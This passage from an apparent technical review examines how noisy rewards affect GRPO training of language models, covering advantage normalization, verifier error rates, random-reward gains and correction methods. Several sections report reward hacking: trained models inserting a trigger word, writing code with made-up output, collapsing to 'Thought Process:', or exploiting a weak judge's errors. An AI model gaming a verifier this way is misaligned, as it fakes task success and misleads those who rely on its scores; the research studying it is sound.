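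The fourth prompt in the example batch had no correct responses, so it contributed nothing to the update. If the verifier accepts one of those eight wrong responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The third group, where one response really was correct, has the same advantages and the same coefficient in the update, 0.331. A single false negative in the first group, where all eight responses were correct, gives a correct response an advantage of −2.65.

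With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes this only moderately worse. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation models, derives this limit and shows that it does not hold for fractional rewards. Suppose the reward is the share of 40 responders who named a recommended item. A recommendation that only one responder named gets a reward of 0.025. If the rest of the group scores zero, the division gives that recommendation the same advantage it would have if all 40 responders had named it. One training run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained successfully after a control on length was added, and the paper describes the amplification as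 a worst case, not the typical outcome.

With continuous rewards, the scores in a group can be arbitrarily close together. If eight responses are equally good and noise alone makes a reward model's scores for them differ by about 0.01, dividing by the group's standard deviation increases those differences to about 1. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this prevents the problem only if the constant is about as large as the noise, and it is typically $10^{-6}$.

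Wang, Li and colleagues (*Pref-GRPO*, 2025) call the result an illusory advantage. They trained image generators on scores from reward models, which often gave similar images nearly identical scores. The scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the reward model. They trace this to a factor of $1/\sigma_r$ in the gradient, where $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. The factor gives a group whose scores differ only by a slight bias as much weight as one with large differences in quality. It does not make the gradient grow without limit, because the centred rewards shrink along with $\sigma_r$.

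#### A lower bound on the gradient error

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a formula for the noise that the division lets through. Write a response's reward as $\bar\mu(x,y)+\varepsilon$, where $\bar\mu$ is the average reward that this response to prompt $x$ would receive and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Let $\hat g$ be GRPO's gradient estimate from $K$ responses, $g$ its expected value, and $u=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Then

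$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\;\ge\;\frac1K\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}\cdot\mathbb E\,\|u\|^2.$$

The bound assumes that the noise has mean zero for every response, that its variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, and that the responses are independent. It also uses the prompt's true mean and standard deviation instead of the group's. Each response contributes a noise term $\varepsilon u/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}$ to the gradient. These terms are uncorrelated with everything else, and averaging over $K$ responses divides their variance by $K$.

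The paper describes the error as growing in inverse proportion to the reward variance. But $\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)$ includes the noise, so the ratio in the middle is the share of the reward variance that is noise, and it can never exceed 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a group's true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, noise makes up 4% of the variance. If the true rewards also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the share is 50%, and the bound is 13 times as high. Without the division, noise would contribute equally to the error in both groups. A scorer's consistent mistakes are part of $\bar\mu$ rather than $\varepsilon$, so the bound treats them as signal.

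#### Filtering prompts by reward variance

Wang, Gui and colleagues test a remedy based on this reasoning, aiming to prevent an agent's reasoning from turning into stock phrases that fit any prompt. They rank the prompts in a batch by within-group reward variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total variance. They attribute the stock phrases to prompts with little reward variance, where the penalties for drift and for low randomness dominate the update. Measured gradients partly support this explanation. The gradient from the penalties was about the same size for all prompts, while the gradient from the rewards grew with reward variance. But the reward gradient was still substantial when variance was almost zero, which is what amplified noise would produce.

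They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on four tasks: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (where the agent crosses slippery ice), mathematics problems, and Countdown (an arithmetic game). The table shows the percentage-point change in peak success rate from filtering.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
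| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 for GRPO, but the four GRPO gains it lists average 2.4. Filtering helped GRPO more than Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so already gives nearly tied groups little weight. That fits the amplification account. But PPO gained the most, and it doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation either, so amplification can't be the whole explanation.

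Another Sokoban experiment split the prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate run on each. Peak success was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Prompts with almost no variance were clearly less useful, though the two lower quarters performed about the same.

Filtering prompts by reward variance fails when the variance is mostly noise. In FrozenLake, Wang, Gui and colleagues made the agent's moves increasingly random. Filtering clearly helped up to 50% randomness, but the benefit disappeared at 80% to 100%, where the prompts most affected by chance had as much variance as the most informative ones. Filtering also needs prompts that differ in variance. In two Sokoban settings where it helped, the standard deviation of the prompts' variances was 1.16 and 1.29 times their mean. In a FrozenLake setting where it lowered GRPO's score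 by 5 points, the ratio was 0.33, so the filter discarded prompts almost at random. A trainer can compute this ratio from one batch, though three settings are too few to set a threshold.

### Small auxiliary rewards in groups that all fail

Trainers often add a small reward for something other than success, such as correct formatting, and expect a small weight to keep its influence small. In a group where every attempt fails, the division cancels that weight. Suppose each attempt receives the same task reward $C$ plus an auxiliary reward $\lambda s_i$. Then

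$$A_i=\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$. The weight $\lambda$ has disappeared. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, states the conditions for this. The differences in $\lambda s_i$ must be much larger than those in any other reward or penalty in the group, and much larger than the small constant in the denominator.

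Wang tested the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with agents built on Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A completed task earned 10 points and a failed task earned 0. An auxiliary reward, based on how accurately the agent predicted its next observation, could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1. Even so, every run that kept this reward under the usual division collapsed. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became perfect and their success rate fell to zero. Auxiliary reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages between about 7 and 9 in the failed groups, and success ended at 0% or 1% in each run.

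Other runs with the 4-billion-parameter model separate the causes. Each figure is the average of the last six validation checks, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. Most figures come from a single run.

| Training setup | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 49.5% |
| Auxiliary reward, usual division | 1.0% |
| Auxiliary reward, no division | 51.6% |
| Auxiliary reward, failed groups removed | 39.6% |
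| Random reward of equal variance, usual division | 23.4% |

Removing the division eliminated the harm. Removing the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but it discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step. A filter for these groups has to check the task reward alone, because the auxiliary reward can make their total rewards differ. The random reward halved the success rate but never caused a complete collapse, since the agent could not learn to earn more of it.

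### One extreme reward hides the others

A learned reward model can return a score far outside its normal range. If one reward in a group of $G$ rises by $\Delta$, the group mean rises by $\Delta/G$, and for large $\Delta$ the standard deviation approaches $|\Delta|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. In the example below, seven responses score 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8. The eighth should score 0.5, but the reward model gives it 10.

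| Response | Advantage with correct score | Advantage with extreme score |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.2 | −1.60 | −0.47 |
| Scored 0.5 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Scored 0.8 | 1.60 | −0.28 |
| The eighth | 0 | 2.64 |

With the extreme score, the update discourages even the best of the other responses about 60% as strongly as the worst. The gap between their advantages shrinks from 3.21 to 0.19. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes the same two effects, advantages that collapse towards zero and advantages with the wrong sign, and attributes them to the unbounded scores of reward models. Bounded rewards can have the same effects. If seven responses score between 0.70 and 0.82 and the eighth gets 0 because the software could not read the judge's verdict, even the worst of the seven gets a positive advantage.

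The division does cap the extreme response's own advantage. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. GRPO's advantages in a group sum to zero and their squares sum to $G$. If one advantage is $a$, the others sum to $-a$, so their squares sum to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Hence

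$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The cap is 2.65 for eight responses and 3.87 for sixteen. As $\Delta$ grows, the extreme response's advantage approaches the cap, and every other advantage approaches $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ with the opposite sign. The cap depends on how many rewards share one mean and standard deviation. Wang's agents ran in groups of four, which would put the cap below 2, but the software pooled the rewards from every step of every episode. With up to 200 rewards pooled, the cap is about 14, which is how the advantages could reach 9.

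Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it has no such cap. In the example, the eighth response would get an advantage of 8.31, while the others would keep their original differences. The advantages within the group have the same proportions with or without the division, but the division keeps most of the damage inside that group. Under Dr. GRPO, the group can dominate the whole update, and if the trainer caps the length of the gradient, every other group's contribution shrinks.

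Li, Tian and colleagues measured the loss of contrast on saved reward-model scores for 5,000 groups of 16 responses. They changed one score per group by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores. At the largest change, the groups' standard deviations grew 28-fold and the other responses kept 3.5% of their original contrast. The experiment tests how sensitive the formula is, but not how often a real reward model makes errors that large. Changing one score by $\Delta$ moves the group mean by $\Delta/G$, which affects small groups most. *MC-GRPO* (2026) therefore replaces the mean with the median, one of several robust baselines.

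### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

All the calculations so far treat an error as an accident. What matters over many updates is whether the accidents have something in common. Let $e(y)$ be the average scoring error for response $y$. Training on the observed rewards then follows

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E[\tilde r]=\nabla\,\mathbb E[r^*]+\nabla\,\mathbb E[e(y)].$$

If the error depends only on whether the response is right, the last term equals $-(\rho^++\rho^-)\nabla\,\mathbb E[r^*]$, and the sum is again $J\,\nabla\,\mathbb E[r^*]$. One false positive may reinforce a response that mentions triangles and the next may reinforce one that uses a table, so the pushes towards these incidental features largely cancel. But if the scorer always accepts responses containing a certain phrase, every such error pushes in the same direction, and the last term points towards that phrase.

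Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call the first kind random noise and the second systematic error. To compare them, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model for up to 500 updates on sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly, and built errors into the verifier. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result.

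Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. When it rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model got past the language detector by repeating English words.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 updates it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rewards were tied and learning stalled. Two others accepted any response containing a particular word, "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. The model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word and still calculated properly, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code and made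 up the output.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often responses contain the trigger before training and to the average advantage those responses would get from an accurate verifier. In further runs with three-token triggers, common triggers associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while common triggers associated with right answers led to a plateau. Rare triggers associated with wrong answers tended to disappear.

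The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. A one-sided error rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

Real verifiers have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that tended to accept responses with a typical reasoning opener. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. But a systematic error is harmful only if the model being trained can find and reproduce it. In one study of programming problems with incomplete unit tests, false positives raised the training reward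 by about 8 points, but they did not become more common over 800 updates and did not affect accuracy on new problems.

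## How much reward noise training withstands

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rate or Fate?* whether random scoring errors change only the speed of training or also its outcome. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped unit test results at random. They ran each setting five times.

### The index J

How much reward noise training withstands depends on $J$, the factor by which random verifier errors scale the expected gradient. $J$ is the verifier's true-positive rate (the share of correct responses it accepts) minus its false-positive rate (the share of incorrect responses it accepts). It can differ greatly from accuracy. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects every response is 90% accurate but has a $J$ of 0.

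Rad and colleagues model a prompt as a choice between a right and a wrong answer, and training as a long series of tiny steps. After GRPO's division, a right response has an average advantage $J/\sigma$ higher than a wrong one, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. With learning rate $\eta$, the success rate $p$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

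One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the update compares right responses with wrong ones and needs both. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely responds to a change in the parameters. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines the direction in which $p$ moves. If $J$ is positive, however small, $p$ rises towards 1. If $J$ is zero, $p$ moves only by chance, and if $J$ is negative, $p$ falls towards 0. Learning slows as $J$ approaches zero from above, but in theory the final success rate stays the same unless training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

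The experiments had no such penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the training problems, or 1,410 updates.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
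| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The runs fall in the order the theory predicts, and the direction of change reverses at $J=0$. But training stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was also faster than the equation predicts, since the drift there should be less than a third as strong as at $J=0.3$. Rad and colleagues suggest one reason may be that a deteriorating model writes longer responses, and the software gives a reward of 0 to any response it cuts off. This would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

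At $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation explains this through the value of $\sigma$ at the start of training. At a success rate of 12.8%, $\sigma$ is 0.44 with the false positives and 0.19 with the false negatives, so learning should be 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. Once the success rate passes 50%, learning should be faster with the false positives. Rad and colleagues say the finding supports their theory, in which the remaining error late in training falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only as $1/t$ with them. That result instead implies that false negatives do more harm.

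The speed of training depends on the type of error as well as on $J$. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J=0.5$ takes about twice as many updates as training with perfect rewards. But for a rise in the success rate from 50% to 99%, their equation gives 1.5 times as many updates if all the errors are false positives and 5.5 times as many if they are all false negatives. For a rise from 1% to 50%, the two figures swap.

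### Random flips and real judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, the software decided at random whether to add noise by inverting every test result for all 16 responses.

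The next table compares training at each noise rate with training on correct results. Training on correct results raised the average reward on 90 validation problems from 0.487 to 0.890. The scores are averages of two evaluations late in training.

| Noise rate | J | Runs | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
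| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 20% noise, the measured loss is below one point, but the intervals include losses of about three or four points. These intervals reflect only the differences between training runs, not the uncertainty from using just 90 problems. At 50% noise, the runs differed so much that the interval includes impossible values.

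With 30% noise, $J$ is 0.4, yet the runs of Plesner and colleagues kept 95% of the gain from clean training. Those of Rad and colleagues at $J=0.3$ kept at most 40%. Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Plesner and colleagues had only 374 training problems, so each came up about 33 times, with new random errors each time, while Rad and colleagues used each problem twice. The clean runs of Plesner and colleagues had also already levelled off.

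The effect of noise also depends on whether rewards flip individually or as a group. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so a noise rate $q$ multiplies the group's expected contribution by $1-2q$, and tied groups stay tied. Flipping individual responses changes their order within the group and creates reward differences in groups that should be tied. At the same 10% noise rate, the best reward was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when single responses did and 0.854 when single test results did, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The last two noisy settings had only two runs each, but another model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with individual flips.

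Two more runs replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge, the reward on the real tests peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The model being trained had learned to exploit the judge's errors, which it can't do with random flips.

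Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, so the smaller one did not fail by rejecting good code. Its precision, the share of accepted results that were correct, was lower. But each judge scored the model it was training, and precision also drops when that model writes worse code. One run per judge is not enough to tell whether the lower precision came from the judge or from the code it scored.

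Plesner and colleagues also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, in 25 combinations, but this experiment cannot show which error is worse because each error applied to a whole group. A false positive on its own gave every response full marks, and a false negative on its own gave every response zero. In both cases all the responses got the same reward and the group contributed nothing, so swapping the two rates has practically no effect on the advantages. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues now say that their results don't establish a general preference for precision.

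### Where the studies agree and conflict

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026. They found broad agreement that random errors mostly slow learning, and that false positives that the model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse. They argue that most of the apparent conflicts between studies come from comparing different kinds of noise.

In the clearest example, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems after replacing some or all of the reference answers with wrong answers the same model had written. Compared with training on clean data, the model scored 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. A model trained only on wrong references did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer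 in a box. With half the references wrong, none of the five modified training methods they tried came within three points of GRPO on clean data.

Unlike a random flip, a wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject every right response to a question and accept a particular wrong one, so $J$ is negative for that question even if the average $J$ is high. The model was also prone to giving these wrong answers. Its average training reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, but its accuracy was lower.

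Real labelling errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples.

Tolerance of random errors also depends on the model. In the decimal-sum experiments of Egashira and colleagues, rejecting half of the right responses at random (false negatives) lowered the Qwen model's score by 1.5 points and the OLMo model's by 13.5. Accepting half of the wrong ones (false positives) lowered the scores by 3.4 and 6.1 points. False positives therefore did more harm to the Qwen model, and false negatives did more harm to the OLMo model. Both models started near a success rate of 20% and finished at 80%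 or more, so each passed through both the range where, in theory, false positives do more harm and the range where false negatives do.

Gupta and Joshi describe an even larger contrast in experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025). Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, after training without noise, and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were inverted. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Llama-3.1-8B may be hard to train even without noise, since its reward in the clean runs of Plesner and colleagues peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

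The training settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used a drift penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. They also count 46 studies that trained a model, 44 of which used a Qwen model, so there is much less evidence about other model families.

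### Why random rewards can raise a score

Relying on Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, made this widely known. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

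A random reward has a $J$ of 0, so its expected gradient is zero and the improvement must come from something else. *Spurious Rewards* suggests that the source is clipping. With the usual limits, a token with a probability of 2% stops contributing once it reaches 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore limits only decreases in the probability of common tokens. Over many random updates, this can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes code-style reasoning.

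*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. Stronger models also write fewer wrong responses that a random reward could reinforce.

Another explanation is memorisation, which *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then push the model towards recalling answers it has already seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's listed training data. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the concern is about the test problems.

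#### The 2026 random-reward probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers cannot fully explain such gains. They used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Some runs with random rewards made large gains when they started from versions saved after the beginning of mid-training, a stage with more mathematics and other selected data.

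Mao and colleagues took one version of the model from the end of pre-training and another from early in mid-training to separate the model's effect from that of the responses it learns from. They trained both on the same responses and random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates per combination.

| Source of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
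| Pre-training version | Pre-training version | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Pre-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Mid-training version | Pre-training version | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The mid-training version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that this version already had unused abilities that random updates could bring out. The gain also depended on the prompt. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

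The best runs make the effect look much larger than it usually was. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. A trainer with only random rewards couldn't have picked out that run, because choosing it by test score requires the correct answers.

#### What a rising score proves

A higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the reward was good. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, so only the remaining 7.7 points are evidence for the correct reward.

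Better formatting can also raise a score. Plesner and colleagues added noise to the test results but not to another part of the reward, a penalty for responses without a code block. With 50% noise, the test results carried no useful information on average, but the best reward still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487.

A more convincing test is to train the same model with random rewards and with a format-only reward, and measure how much more it improves with the real reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend both comparisons, along with testing a second model family and using a benchmark newer than the model. Because results under random rewards vary so much, the comparison should use the average of several runs, not the best one.

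### Deciding what to fix

False positives that follow a pattern are the first concern, because a model can learn to produce them. The effect of random errors depends on the success rate. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, a 20% false-positive rate leaves GRPO with 53% of its signal in large groups, while a 20% false-negative rate leaves 88%. If noise dominates the gradient, restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes about 3.5 times as many responses with these false positives and 1.3 times as many with these false negatives. At a 90% success rate, the figures for false positives and false negatives swap. False positives are therefore the greater concern when training mainly on hard problems.

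More responses help when $J$ is positive and the errors are independent. Larger groups can provide them only if the errors vary between responses within a group. If a single error affects a whole group, as in the main experiment of Plesner and colleagues, the trainer needs more prompts, or more passes over the same prompts if the error is unlikely to recur. A wrong reference answer recurs on every pass. Adding correctly labelled prompts dilutes its effect, but Zhu and Kang still measured lower performance with 10% wrong references.

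More data cannot compensate for a verifier whose $J$ is zero or negative. A trainer can estimate $J$ by auditing responses from the current model. If the verifier rejects 20% of 200 right responses and accepts 10% of 200 wrong ones, the estimate is 0.70, plus or minus 0.07. Each type of task should have its own estimate, because the average can hide a negative $J$ on some of them. A verifier with a $J$ of 0.9 on nine tenths of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest has an average of 0.76, but it trains the model to fail on the remaining tenth.

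A better verifier is also the remedy for false positives that the model has learned to trigger, though it need not be perfect or used for every update. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted wrong responses containing the word "python". When it accepted only 80% of these responses, training did not fully collapse, but learning was much slower. When it accepted 50%, learning was almost normal. They also switched to an accurate verifier for some of the updates. Doing so for one update in ten was mostly enough where training had only stalled, but preventing the collapse took one in two.

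## Correcting the rewards and the baseline

When a better verifier costs too much, a trainer can correct the rewards or change the baseline, depending on what the trainer knows. If the error rates have been measured, the trainer can undo the average effect of the errors. If the reward model estimates its own uncertainty, the trainer can give less weight to the more uncertain scores. With neither, the trainer can still compute a steadier baseline from the rewards alone.

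### Inverting known error rates

*Noise-corrected GRPO* borrows a correction from supervised learning with mislabelled data. It replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J},\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.286 for an accepted response and −0.143 for a rejected one. The corrected reward averages 1 for right responses, which are accepted 80% of the time, and 0 for wrong responses, which are accepted 10% of the time.

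In GRPO this changes nothing by itself, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The method therefore also replaces the divisor with $\sqrt Z$, where $Z$ estimates the variance that error-free rewards would have had:

$$Z=s^2_{\hat r}-\frac{m\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-)+(1-m)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2}.$$

Here $m$ and $s^2_{\hat r}$ are the mean and sample variance of the corrected rewards in the group, and the fraction is the variance that random errors add. If $Z$ is zero or negative, the method uses a small positive floor instead. Dr. GRPO has no divisor, so it needs only the corrected rewards.

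To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. They then trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and APPS (programming problems).

| Task | Model trained | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
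|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS | Qwen3-0.6B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The correction raised scores by 0.5 to 15.5 points in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons that used artificial errors at known rates.

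Why the correction helped is less clear. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so with Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but doesn't change the direction of the reward gradient. Adam cancels most of the remaining change in scale, so leaving the rewards alone and multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ would give nearly the same update. The weaker relative penalty may be why Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with error-free ones. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization. An error-free run with a weaker drift penalty would be a fairer comparison.

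The GRPO experiments also show how much results vary by chance. One setting corrected the rewards but divided by the corrected rewards' own standard deviation, which gives the same advantages as no correction at all. Its accuracy still differed from the uncorrected runs by −3.7, +0.8 and −0.3 points. The paper takes the 3.7-point drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but almost all of it must be chance. The drop is also larger than the full correction's gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points.

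Misestimated rates do little harm in Dr. GRPO unless the estimate of $J$ has the wrong sign, because otherwise they only change the size of the advantages. The paper proves that checking 747 right and 747 wrong answers puts the estimate of $J$ within 0.108 of the true value with 95% confidence. That is a relative error of at most 23% for one of the mathematics reward models and 18% for the other.

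GRPO is more sensitive to errors in the assumed error rates. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and it accepts one response in a group of eight. With the right rates, that response gets an advantage of 4.7. If the correction assumes both rates are 14%, the advantage rises to 12.9. When the verifier accepts four of the eight responses, the same mistake only raises the advantage of each accepted response from 1.13 to 1.23.

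Spoiled reference answers may also be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes the model makes. A single pair of rates cannot correct the rewards on a task where $J$ is negative. Separate rates for each task would fix this, but would give the most weight to the tasks with the noisiest rewards.

### Down-weighting lopsided groups

An accepted response is least trustworthy when the model rarely succeeds. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the total change in a group's advantages when one accepted response turns out to be wrong. In a group of eight, the total is 5.3 if that response was the only one accepted and 3.5 if it was one of four.

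Their method, S-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in each group by a weight $w$. It chooses $w$ to minimise the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the one that error-free rewards would give. Both advantages have a variance of 1, so the best weight is the correlation between them. For an error rate $q$ in both directions and an observed group mean $\bar r$, this is

$$w=(1-2q)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}},\qquad t=\frac{\bar r-q}{1-2q},$$

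where $t$ is the estimated true success rate, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

In a large group, the same expression gives the share of GRPO's signal that remains after random errors. The errors have already shrunk the update by this factor. S-GRPO shrinks it again, whereas noise-corrected GRPO is meant to reverse the shrinkage, so the two methods treat a lone success in opposite ways. The table shows the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight with a 10% error rate in each direction.

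| Accepted | GRPO | Noise-corrected GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 4.68 | 1.11 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 1.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.80 |

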